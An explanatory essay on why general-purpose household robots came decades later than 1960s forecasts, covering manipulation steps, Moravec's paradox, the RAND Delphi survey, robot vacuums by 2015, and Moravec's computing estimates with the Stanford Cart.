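# Why general-purpose household robots arrived decades later than predicted: computing, data and networks

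## What is a general-purpose household robot, and what does a chore ask of it?

A general-purpose household robot is a machine that does many different chores in an ordinary home, such as clearing the table, loading the dishwasher and putting away the laundry. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that experts in the 1950s had expected such machines within a decade or two, and admitted that robotics had failed "rather completely" to deliver them. In 2026 robots are only beginning to do housework. Proposed causes of the delay include slow computers, poor sensors, slow image transfer, a shortage of recorded practice and the difficulty of passing trained results between laboratories. Other proposed causes are the programming methods and the robots' bodies, reliability and price. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of what a robot must be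 able to do to complete a chore.

The official definitions in robotics do not quite fit the idea of a general-purpose household robot. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" for automation in industry, and a service robot as one that performs useful tasks for people or equipment, such as cooking and cleaning. A robot vacuum cleaner and a robot butler are therefore both service robots, and only the factory arm is called "multipurpose". The word means that an engineer can reprogram the arm for another job, but once installed, the arm typically repeats a few tasks on a few familiar parts.

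Roboticists call grasping, moving and changing objects with a robot's arms and hands manipulation. Factory arms are very good at it, largely because engineers arrange the world around them. *Challenges for Robot Manipulation in Human Environments* (Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara, 2007) explains that mechanical feeders present each part in the same position, engineers control the lighting, and people usually have to keep out while the arm moves. The robot's programs can then treat the state of the world as nearly certain. In a home, by contrast, a cup may stand on the table, in the sink or upside down in a cabinet. Objects wear and change in appearance, cloth and liquids have no fixed shape, and people and pets wander through.

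In *HERB 2.0*, an account of a two-armed robot for kitchens and offices, Srinivasa, Berenson and colleagues (2012) argue that factories have a structure that suits robots, while homes have one that suits people. They think clutter is too simple an explanation for the difference, since a bin of nuts and bolts in a car plant can be as cluttered as a kitchen. They also explain that a home robot has to be general because a kitchen, unlike a car plant, has no room for hundreds of machines that do a few tasks each.

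A single-task appliance avoids most of the difficulty because its makers can design everything around one job. Popular Science reported in 2026 that a robot from the French start-up Gobano Robotics had folded white towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a success rate of 99.5 percent, at 68 percent of a human worker's output. The same article describes a home robot from Weave Robotics that only folds laundry and costs $7,999 plus $450 a month. Success rates on a single task are weak evidence of how well a robot would handle several different chores, such as folding towels and then finding cups.

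### One cup, from table to tray

Researchers have tested robots on clearing cups for nearly twenty years. *The Robotic Busboy*, by Srinivasa, Ferguson and colleagues, describes a system shown in public in 2007, in which a wheeled base collected mugs from people and a fixed arm loaded them into a dishwasher rack. A few years later, *Towards Reliable Grasping and Manipulation in Household Environments*, by Ciocarlie, Hsiao and colleagues at the company Willow Garage, described a complete set of programs with which the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, could pick up household objects. *RoboColosseum* (2026) includes a version of the chore in a university canteen in Singapore, where a robot has 40 seconds to put a spoon, a fork, a cup and the cup's cap into a tray, whereas the busboy arm took 51 seconds on average for a single mug.

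The chore begins with sensing. The PR2 carried a tilting laser scanner and stereo cameras, which produced a point cloud, a set of points in space where the sensors had detected a surface. This step depends on the quality of the sensors and on the link that carries their readings to a computer. The link's bandwidth is how much data it carries per second, and its latency is how long a message takes to arrive. Onboard computing runs on the robot, and off-board computing runs on a separate machine that the robot reaches by cable or radio. Bandwidth and latency matter more when the computing is off-board. ITPro's *Robo-butlers in just ten years* describes an early mug-clearing robot by Srinivasa and Ferguson that ran on two PCs mounted on it, with the eventual goal of running it from a home PC over a wireless connection. HERB 2.0, a later robot from Srinivasa's group, instead carried three laptops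 so that most of its work would not depend on the wireless network.

Next the software has to locate the cup among the points. The PR2's programs fitted a flat plane to the table top, grouped the points above it into clusters, and treated each cluster as one object. This takes computing, and it relies on the programmers' knowledge that household objects usually rest on flat surfaces. If two objects stand too close together, their clusters merge, so the experimenters presented objects in groups of three to keep them apart. They list heavy clutter among the conditions the system could not handle. The robot also has to know what to do with each object it finds. In a table-tidying task in *RobotAgentBench* (2026), waste goes into bins and a wallet or a sunglasses case goes into a storage basket, so a robot that drops the wallet into a bin fails even if it picked it up neatly.

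The arm also needs the cup's pose, meaning its position and orientation. The busboy's software found the centre of each mug by comparing the camera picture with a stored template, then searched a ring around the centre for the handle's colour. The PR2's software compared each cluster with a database of three-dimensional models. In a test with 15 objects, ten of them in the database, it recognised the known objects in 15 of 20 sightings and twice mistook an unknown object for a known one. Only two of these seven errors spoiled a grasp, partly because the model of a similarly shaped cup is often close enough. Pose estimation depends on sensor quality and stored shape data. The busboy's builders list a misread handle among the causes of failed pickups.

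Once the cup is on its internal map, the robot can plan a path, a search that takes computing. The PR2's software divided the space around the arm into cells, marked the cells that contained something, and looked for a movement that avoided them. The busboy's planner grew two branching sets of trial movements, one from the arm's current position and one from the goal, until they met. The slower the computer, the longer the robot stands still before it moves. Until about 2000, roboticists measured computer speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and Moravec guessed that a robot would need about 5,000 MIPS to do almost any simple chore.

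Sometimes the arm has no free path to an object. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) sets up a scene in which other objects surround the target so tightly that the gripper does not fit. The robot has to push those objects aside, pick up the target, and place it in the correct container. The planner must choose an order of actions as well as a route for the arm, and pushing the wrong object can make the scene worse.

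The robot must then grasp the object. The PR2 stored about 600 stable grasps for each known object, which a simulator had worked out beforehand in more than four hours of computing per object. For an unknown object, the software used rules of thumb, such as lining up the hand with the object's long axis and closing around the middle. The busboy likewise chose from hundreds of stored grasps and tested them in turn for collisions. Knowledge from earlier practice can therefore replace computing at the moment of action, which matters a good deal for a robot with a slow computer.

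As the fingers close, the robot adjusts by feel. Each fingertip of the PR2 carried 22 touch sensors. If one finger made contact early, the arm shifted so that the closing hand did not push the object away. Ciocarlie and colleagues tried 68 grasps on 30 unfamiliar objects with and without these corrections. The robot lifted the object 66 times with them and 60 times without. This step depends on touch sensors and low latency, since the correction must arrive before the cup tips over.

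Last, the robot must recover from a slip. The busboy's software compared the positions of the finger joints with those expected for a hand holding a mug, and a large difference meant that the mug was missing. During a four-hour public demonstration, the arm loaded about 200 mugs and dropped or missed about 20. In a more orderly test, it managed 19 out of 20. In *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026), a two-armed robot passing bowls from one hand to the other fails in similar ways. The right gripper misses the rim, or the left takes too shallow a hold and the bowl falls when the right lets go. Recovery requires knowing what failure looks like and having sensors good enough to detect it. Without recovery, if each of seven steps works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the cup arrives only about 70% of the time.

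### Two ways to supply the knowledge

A laboratory can buy computing, sensors and links, but for decades a robot's knowledge came from programmers. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, recalls in *Easy Things Are Hard* that he, Seymour Papert and their students spent several years on a robot that could build with children's blocks. It took hundreds of small programs with names like Move, See and Grasp. Afterwards they wondered whether even a thousand such skills would let a child fill a pail with sand.

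Programs of this kind handle only the situations their programmers foresaw. Moravec gives an example in *Mind Children* (1988), in a passage excerpted on biblio-excerptise. A robot sent to fetch a cup finds the door closed, knocks, and keeps knocking until somebody opens it. *The Universal Robot* (1991) sketches a simple remedy, in which the program has several ways of doing each step, each with a numerical weight. A collision lowers the weights of the choices that led to it, and completing a task raises the weights of the choices that led to success. Over many repetitions, the robot comes to favour what works in that kitchen.

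A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement, and today it is usually a neural network trained on episodes. An episode is a recording of one attempt at a task, including the robot's sensor readings and movements. Many episodes come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Kemp and colleagues point out that an advantage of teleoperation is that the recording captures everything the operator sensed through the robot and everything the operator did. Engineers measure the computing used in training in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A vision-language-action model is a policy built from a model already trained on images and text. It takes camera pictures and an instruction, and outputs movements.

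Whether any of this is worthwhile depends on transfer, which means working with objects, homes, tasks or robot bodies that were not in the training data. Kemp and colleagues report an early case from Stanford University, where Ashutosh Saxena and others trained a program on simulated images of five types of object, including books, cups and pencils. A real arm could then lift many everyday objects that were not in the training images. The scenes were fairly tidy, though, mostly with high-contrast objects on a white background, and Kemp and colleagues thought it unclear whether the method would work in realistic clutter. Clutter still causes trouble. In the crowded scenes of *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, a recent vision-language-action model called π0.5 sometimes failed to move on from pushing to grasping, or pushed away the object it was supposed to pick up.

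There is still a good case for hand-written programs when the state of the world is known and the objects are rigid. Kemp and colleagues find it hard to imagine anything better than explicit models under those conditions, and the PR2 completed 29 of 30 pick-and-place operations with them. But programmers must spend more time on these programs with every new object and every new kind of mishap. A learned policy instead requires training episodes and FLOPs, and then needs computing at every moment while it runs.

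### Moravec's paradox

A person clearing a table doesn't notice the steps above. Moravec's paradox is that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and the reverse. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalls the early 1970s, when researchers first attached cameras and arms to computers that could already prove theorems. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Twenty years later, a computer could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but no robot could reliably pick up the pieces.

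Moravec's explanation is that survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain evolved to do both efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it. They don't notice how good they are at picking up cups because everyone else can do it too.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts part of this explanation but argues that a skill's age is not enough. Basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. The skill must also have been under strong selection. Erdil adds that evolution cannot have written skills directly into the human genome, which holds a few hundred megabytes, because the brain's connections hold something like 100 terabytes by Erdil's estimate. Evolution can only have shaped how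 the brain learns, and each person then acquires the skill through practice. If that is right, a robot without practice lacks something that every child needs to acquire these skills.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. It argues that researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and those that are hopeless for both, so the tasks that remain seem to show an inverse relation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. The essay also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning produced a breakthrough by combining ideas mostly from the 1980s with newer graphics processors. The objection seems right if the paradox is meant as a law for predicting what machines will do next, but it doesn't change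 the historical record of robots that needed hours to stack blocks. The vision example also suggests that "hard for machines" can mean "hard on the computers of the day", in which case the paradox describes the delay without explaining it.

### Necessary, sufficient and binding

An explanation of the delay can claim that something was a necessary condition, a sufficient condition or a binding constraint. A condition is necessary if the robot cannot do the chore without it, and sufficient if having it guarantees that the robot can do the chore. A binding constraint is the limit that, if it alone were lifted, would let progress continue. For example, the PR2's touch sensors were not necessary for most objects, since the robot lifted 60 out of 68 without using them. They were not sufficient either, because no fingertip sensor could have helped the software separate two objects that stood too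 close together. But adding touch and changing nothing else removed six of the eight failures, so the lack of touch feedback was the binding constraint for that task at that point.

Teleoperation offers a similar test for a whole robot. Kemp and colleagues report that by 2007 people operating robots remotely had used a power drill and fetched a drink from a refrigerator, slowly and with considerable effort. The person supplied the perception and judgement, but the body was still the robot's, so the body cannot have been what prevented robots from doing these particular tasks at all. It may well have limited how fast and how reliably they could do them.

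Two limits can also hold at once. A robot may lack both the episodes needed to train a policy and a computer fast enough to run it. Lifting either limit alone then changes nothing, so neither is strictly the binding constraint, although both must be lifted. Dates matter because if a limit eased and household robots still failed to appear for another ten years, that limit was at most one of several. Moravec accepted a similar test of his belief that enough computing would eventually bring human-level skill. The belief would be wrong if robots had the computing power of a whole brain and still lacked some human or animal skill.

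## What was predicted, and what had arrived by 2015?

Most of the forecasts that household robots failed to meet date from the 1960s. They range from a multi-round survey to a single remark in a newspaper, and only some of the forecasters knew much about what robots could do. The survey is the most useful because its organisers recorded who answered, what they said and how much they disagreed.

### The RAND survey of 1963-64

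The survey came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly on military questions. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked experts to look up to fifty years ahead using the Delphi technique. The experts answered questionnaires separately instead of debating face to face, so that nobody could win by talking well or had to defend an earlier opinion in public. RAND approached about 150 people, and 82 replied at least once. Most of the 82 were engineers, physical scientists or mathematicians, and 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction authors Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, each received four questionnaires about two months apart.

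The panels suggested which developments to date. For each one, respondents estimated the probability that it would happen in each of a series of future periods, and the researchers worked out the year by which each person gave it an even chance of having happened. The median is the middle of these years, and the quartiles mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. In later rounds, the researchers told each panel what the majority thought and asked dissenters for their reasons.

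The automation panel's final list of 25 items includes the widespread use of robot services for refuse collection, as "household slaves" and as sewer inspectors. Gordon and Helmer drew the dates as bars on a chart, ordered by median, and robots come sixteenth. The median for robots therefore lies between those of the twelfth item, automatic decision-making by management (1979), and the eighteenth, a machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests (1990). It is probably later than 1984, since Gordon and Helmer left robots out of their sketch of the world in 1984 and put "many menial robot services" into their sketch of 2000.

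This forecast is weaker than it sounds when people repeat it as "experts expected robot servants by the late 1980s". It gave the year by which the panel saw an even chance of such robots, and the panels' uncertainty was greater for more distant developments. Across the survey, when the median estimate was *x* years away, the lower quartile was on average about two-thirds of *x* away and the upper quartile about five-thirds of *x* away. Gordon and Helmer also asked three panels, including the automation panel, for the year by which they felt 90 percent confident, and this was typically 1.8 times as far off as the even-chance year. If the robot item followed both patterns and had a median between 1985 and 1990, a quarter of the panel put the even chance no earlier than about 1999 to 2007, and the typical member would have been 90 percent confident only by about 2002 to 2011. That member would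 have had little reason to be surprised that the robots had not arrived by 1995, but good reason to be surprised by 2015.

The panel was also small. It returned 54 questionnaires, between 10 and 19 in each round, and 42 percent of its members answered only once. Gordon and Helmer admit that respondents could not be equally competent on every question, and that they had sometimes asked for an exact date for something that would develop gradually. Clarifying what it meant for a machine to "comprehend" an IQ test moved the median forecast from 1995 to 1990 and the upper quartile from 2025 to 2000. The robot item covers a dustman, a housemaid and a sewer inspector, whose jobs pose quite different problems, and nobody can now tell which one a respondent had in mind. In Gordon and Helmer's own sketches of the future, household robots appear by name only in the one for 2100, which they offered as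 a list of things that thoughtful people found conceivable.

Still, the panel took the prospect seriously. Its members proposed ten measures against unemployment caused by automation, including a law to protect household and service jobs. They rated that law undesirable, unlikely and of almost no use.

The robots on sale at the time were factory arms, and according to The New York Review of Books, Joseph Engelberger's Unimate had sold no more than thirty units by 1964. In the late 1950s Ford's manufacturing chief, Del Harder, had looked at the specifications and said the company could use two thousand the next day, but he did not order that many. Only the car companies, with their high wage bills, were willing to experiment.

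### Did the tasks that need a body slip further?

Several items on the same panel's list did not require a robot. The panel's median dates for automated libraries, automated lookup of legal information and grammatically correct automatic translation all fell between 1974 and 1979. By 2015 lawyers routinely searched case law by computer, and anyone with a smartphone could get a rough translation of a foreign menu, but no household robot on the market did more than one chore. On this comparison, household robots fell further behind their predicted date than these software tasks did.

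The comparison has exceptions, though. Translation needs no body, but it was also decades late, and in 2015 its grammar was still often wrong. A machine that could take a whole IQ test and score above 150 needs no body either, and it was still missing in 2015, 25 years after its median date. Automated rapid transit is physical, but by 2015 driverless trains were carrying passengers in several cities. These trains run on their own track, in surroundings that engineers have prepared much as they prepare a factory. The unprepared home may therefore have held back the household robot more than the need for a body did. With so few items this is only a suggestion, but it fits the difference between factories and homes that Srinivasa and colleagues describe.

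Later reviews of the survey don't settle the matter, because they count a forecast as correct once the thing exists, however late it came. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, lists 13 forecasts as on target, including automated translation, and five as big misses, including fusion power and a manned landing on Mars. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short review for RAND, also counts translation as a success and adds that robotics has eliminated some jobs. Neither gives a verdict on household robots. Bauman remarks that animals aren't doing our housework yet, referring to the science panel's forecast that apes and cetaceans would be bred for low-grade labour, for which the median year was 2020.

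### What other informed people expected

The most famous forecast of the period came from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, who wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The sentence is often dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960. As a forecast of technology in 1980, it was badly wrong.

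Simon was more careful in the rest of the passage, where he distinguished what machines could do from what it would pay to have them do. By the principle of comparative advantage, employers give machines the work at which they most outperform people and leave the rest to people, even if machines could do all of it. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that require flexible manipulation of rough surroundings, and in some face-to-face services. Clearing a kitchen table is a job of the first kind. Simon overestimated the machines, but he identified the kind of work they would be slowest to take over. Chess requires no manipulation, yet his 1957 forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years was about thirty years late.

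Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* reports that experts at the Stanford Research Institute described an automated kitchen for the year 2000. A housewife would plan the week's menu, put the food into the proper storage spaces and feed her program to a small computer. Mechanical arms would then fetch, cook and serve the food. Similarly programmed robots would wash the dishes, vacuum the rugs, clean the windows and cut the grass.

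This amounts to moving a factory into the house. The arms can find the food because somebody has put it in the location set in the program, and the plan makes no provision for a cup left on the stairs. As evidence that such machines were coming, the essay cited an arm built by Edward Fredkin, the founder of a computer company, that could see a thrown ball and catch it. Fredkin expected it to play ping-pong soon. Catching a ball requires difficult timing, but it involves only one object of known shape, with nothing else in the way.

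A year or so later the Commission on the Year 2000, a group of scholars led by the sociologist Daniel Bell, published its first working papers. Americans could expect computers and robots in the home by 2000, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Year 2000* (1967). Herman Kahn, a member of the commission, added a list of 100 likely innovations that included home computers and a pocket telephone. By 2000 millions of American households had both, but none had a robot that could do the housework.

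Asimov was more cautious. In August 1964, a month before RAND published its survey, he imagined a visit to a World's Fair in 2014, in a passage that The Dish's *No Flying Cars Yet* reprints. He predicted that robots would be "neither common nor very good". The prize exhibit might be a large, clumsy, slow robot housemaid that could pick things up, arrange them and clean. Visitors would scatter rubbish on the floor for the fun of watching it sort what to throw away from what to keep.

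He expected even this much because of IBM's exhibit at the 1964 fair, where computers translated Russian into English. He thought that if machines were already that clever, much smaller ones could serve as the brains of robots in fifty years. Moravec's paradox undermines this inference, but Asimov was still about right on how common and how good robots would be. The BBC's *World's Fair* (2014) revisited the forecast, and Scientific American (2014) credited him with anticipating single-duty household robots. The housemaid, however, is a general-purpose machine, and in 2014 nobody could buy one.

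By the late 1970s some leading researchers would no longer name a date. John McCarthy had founded Stanford's artificial intelligence project in 1963, and Moravec later said that its aim was to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Muehlhauser found a 1978 magazine or newspaper article which reported that McCarthy put domestic robots "anywhere from five to 500 years away". The year before, McCarthy had said that artificial intelligence needed conceptual breakthroughs, and had estimated the requirement as 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first. So he thought that a lack of ideas was holding the field back and that large-scale engineering could wait. Moravec, who based his own dated forecasts on the growth of computer speed, thought nearly the opposite. Forecasts for industry had become slower too. Ayres (1981) expected the change to programmable automation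 to continue for many decades, even in factories.

| Who, and when | What they forecast | For when | What existed at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any human work, with people keeping an advantage in rough manual jobs | 1980 | Factory arms that carmakers had only begun to consider |
| RAND automation panel, 1964 | Widespread robot services, including "household slaves" | Even chance by a year between 1979 and 1990 | No more than 30 Unimates sold |
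| Asimov, 1964 | A clumsy robot housemaid as an exhibit, with robots uncommon and not very good | 2014 | Computers translating Russian at the World's Fair |
| Stanford Research Institute experts, about 1966 | Arms that cook and serve, and robots that wash up, clean and mow | 2000 | Fredkin's ball-catching arm |
| Commission on the Year 2000, 1967 | Computers and robots in American homes | 2000 | Neither in ordinary homes |
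| McCarthy, 1978 | Domestic robots | 5 to 500 years later | Laboratory robots that stacked blocks |

### Publicity and fiction

Some of the best-known images of the household robot were not forecasts in this sense. In 1959 the appliance maker Whirlpool demonstrated a self-driving floor cleaner at the American National Exhibition in Moscow, but did not bring it to market. A demonstration at a national exhibition shows what a company would like visitors to imagine, not necessarily what its engineers expect to sell. In the 1980s toy companies sold small robots for the home, among them Tomy's Dustbot of 1985, which turned round when it sensed an edge and had a tiny built-in vacuum and a decorative broom and dustpan.

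Journalists sometimes exaggerated more than advertisers. In 1970 *Life* magazine published an article on Shakey, a wheeled robot from the Stanford Research Institute, which had also described the kitchen of 2000. The writer, Brad Darrach, claimed that Shakey could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that the robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors". Darrach also quoted Marvin Minsky as promising, in three to eight years, a machine with average human intelligence that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky denied saying this, and Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The Minsky quotation therefore belongs with the publicity, although it is often cited as an expert's prediction.

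Fiction came closest to predicting a product that people later bought. Robert Heinlein's 1956 novel *The Door into Summer* has a vacuum cleaner that searches for dirt all day and returns to its stall to recharge. But the machine does only one task, and Heinlein, as a novelist, did not have to predict when it would be built.

### How far does memory favour the failures?

People tend to repeat predictions that sound foolish and leave out the qualifications. Simon's sentence is usually quoted without the paragraph about rough manual work. Muehlhauser concludes that optimism did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that writers commonly exaggerate the hype behind some of the best-known predictions. Opinion was divided even at the time. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42 percent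 thought it would take more than 50. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, a 1973 Delphi study by Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, opens its abstract with the view that machines were "still remote" from the complexity of human thought.

Selection also favours forecasts that came out well. Asimov's survives for that reason, and Gordon, a co-author of the RAND survey, found 13 successes in it and five failures. A fairer sample would include every forecast a group made, and would be fixed before anyone knew the outcome. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) came close to this by asking the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions, which proved over-optimistic after only eight years. That study wasn't about robots, but together with the automation panel's list it suggests that the optimism was real and that the famous quotations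 exaggerate it. It is hard to say by how much, because nobody seems to have collected the forecasts of people who expected household robots late or never.

The length of the delay also depends on which forecast is used. In 2015, household robots were between 25 and 36 years overdue by the RAND panel's median forecast, 15 years overdue by the Stanford Research Institute's kitchen forecast, and about one year overdue by Asimov's housemaid forecast. The RAND figure is the best starting point because a whole panel produced it and it comes with a definite probability, although that probability was only one half.

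### The position in 2015

By 2015 millions of homes had a robot, and it was nearly always a vacuum cleaner. Electrolux had shown its Trilobite in 1996 and launched it in 2001 at $1,800. It often bumped into things, stopped short of walls and left small areas uncleaned, and it failed commercially. The American company iRobot introduced the Roomba in 2002. It changed direction when it met an obstacle and could detect a steep drop such as a staircase, and it became the first commercially successful robot vacuum. In 2010 Neato Robotics added a laser, which let its machine map a room and clean in straight lines, and in 2015 iRobot and Dyson introduced models that mapped with cameras. In 2016 iRobot said that robots made up 20 percent of worldwide vacuum cleaner sales.

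A robot vacuum works in homes that haven't been prepared for it, with chair legs and trailing cables in its way, but it doesn't have to identify or grasp anything. If it misses a patch of carpet, it can cover it the next day, whereas a robot that drops and breaks a cup can't correct the mistake by trying again.

Robots that could grasp household objects were still in laboratories. The PR2 and HERB could pick them up only within limits that their builders described in detail. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest whose finals took place in June 2015, the robots worked with remote human operators. No shop sold a robot that could clear a table, load a dishwasher and put away the laundry.

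## How much computing did a robot need, and how much did it have?

Hans Moravec argued in 1999 that robots lacked an adequate artificial brain, since the arms in car factories showed that a mechanical body good enough for manual work already existed. He estimated how many MIPS (million instructions per second) that brain would need and by what year computers would reach that speed. Few other explanations of the delay include numbers and dates, and readers can now compare his with what happened.

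### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started his estimate with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do some of the same work. Circuits in the retina detect edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for a similar detection, so a computer would have to execute 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match one retina.

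He then scaled up by weight. The retina's processing circuits weigh about 0.02 grams and a human brain about 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million, which he rounded up to 100 million MIPS. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) expressed the same rate as about 50,000 MIPS per gram of nerve tissue, which can be used to estimate the computing equivalent of any animal's brain from its weight.

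Moravec's earlier estimates were lower. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his first, in the early 1970s, was about a million MIPS, based on a comparison of switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, set out a version of this method. He assumed that the brain had 40 billion neurons and treated each as a switch that can change once a millisecond, which allows 40 trillion changes a second. The PDP-10, the large computer that most artificial intelligence laboratories then used, executed about a million instructions a second. Each instruction was a choice among 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits, so the machine processed at most 27 million bits a second. He concluded that the brain was about a million times as powerful.

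In the mid-1980s he switched to basing his estimate on the retina, scaled it up to the whole brain by number of neurons, and got 10 million MIPS. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because most neurons in the brain are much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 million MIPS, a hundred times his estimate of about twenty years earlier.

The first step, from the retina to 1,000 MIPS, is the best supported. In the 1976 essay, Moravec reported that a PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to do one simple operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points. A picture with a million points would have taken 160 seconds, if it had fitted into the memory. Doing this ten times a second, as the retina does, would have taken 1,600 such computers, each running at a little under 1 MIPS, which agrees well enough with the figure of 1,000 MIPS.

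The step from the retina to the brain is much weaker. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000, but he scaled by volume, which multiplies it by 100,000. He did not show that a large neuron does a hundred times the work of a small one, as scaling by volume assumes. By 2003 he was calling the extrapolation "risky" and using it because he had nothing better.

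Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS also assumes an efficient program. Shared among 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, since one can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure is for a program that reproduces what a group of about a thousand neurons does as a whole. Programmers could write one for edge detection because they knew what the retina does, but they did not know what the groups of neurons that guide a hand to a cup do. The estimated computing would therefore be enough only for somebody who already had the right program. John McCarthy objected in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the ideas of the time might not supply one even with a billion times the computing.

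Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position, so at chess Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his figure for the human brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, and one-third or one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible. The match therefore lends his estimate little support.

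### Thirty years at one MIPS

Researchers had far less computing power than a robot needed, whatever the exact requirement. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, calls the period from 1960 to 1990 "the long stall". The prices and speeds below come from that chapter and his other papers of the late 1990s.

| Period | Typical computer for artificial intelligence research | Rough price | Speed in MIPS |
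|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX minicomputer | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |
| 1993 | Personal computer | A few thousand dollars | 10 |
| 1997 | Personal computer | A few thousand dollars | Over 100 |
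| 1999 | High-end desktop computer | Not stated | 1,000 |

Computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990. Research laboratories used the gain to buy cheaper computers and more of them, partly because they had less to spend. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the American government paid for large machines in case artificial intelligence suddenly succeeded. Military research money fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and the laboratories worked through the 1970s on ageing PDP-10 computers while the weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then more research groups were sharing it.

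Researchers also wanted computers of their own. Many people shared each PDP-10, and in 1976 Moravec estimated that this cut the power available to each of them about tenfold. A researcher who moved from a shared PDP-10 to a Sun-3 of their own therefore had much more computing power, although both machines ran at about 1 MIPS. The flat line in Moravec's chart does not show this improvement.

Researchers' beliefs also played a part. Reasoning and game-playing programs performed at modest human levels on 1 MIPS, and according to Moravec, the dominant view in the laboratories was that the right program could give a machine of that speed any human skill. The few people working on vision and robots knew otherwise, since a single image filled the memory and took hours to analyze seriously, but the field bought its computers for other work. By 1990 a 1-MIPS machine cost $1,000 and most researchers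 had one. They didn't need anything cheaper, so further gains went into speed, which then doubled about once a year.

During the stall, computers shrank from the size of a room to a size that a person could carry, so a mobile robot could have its computer on board.

### Ten minutes a metre

The Stanford Cart was a television camera on wheels that sent its pictures by radio to a computer in the laboratory. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes how it avoided obstacles. At each stop, the camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures. The program picked out about 30 distinctive patches in the middle picture, searched for them in the other eight, and used each patch's shift between pictures to calculate its distance. It compared all 36 possible pairs of pictures so that a few wrong matches would not spoil the result. Then it planned a route, drove the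 Cart less than a metre along it, and began again.

Each of these steps took 10 to 15 minutes, and a 20-metre course with two or three major obstacles took about five hours. The program was so slow that outdoor shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops. It had been using their sharp edges as landmarks, so the movement caused errors.

Moravec divided the 15 minutes into three roughly equal parts. In the first, the program turned the camera's signal into nine usable pictures. This was slow because the equipment spoiled so many frames that the program took 30 for each picture and averaged the good ones. In the second, it found and matched patches, and in the third it produced the map, the route and diagrams for the researchers. The last two parts together took about ten minutes per step. Moravec rated the computer, a later model of the PDP-10, at 1.5 MIPS, while *Stanford Cart*, a history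 of the robot, puts it at about 2.5. Those two parts therefore took very roughly 1 to 1.5 billion instructions per step, which a 1,000-MIPS desktop of 1999 would have executed in a second or two.

Slow computing does not account for the Cart's mistakes, though, and two kinds of them could be repaired without a faster computer. The Cart often failed to notice obstacles that Moravec had made from plain white cardboard, which gave the program few patches to track. When he looked into the collisions, he found that the program had correctly measured some points on the obstacle at the previous stop, but a later filtering step had thrown them out. In the other kind of failure, the program lost track of where the Cart was. That fault almost disappeared when he changed the filtering and reran the program on the recorded pictures.

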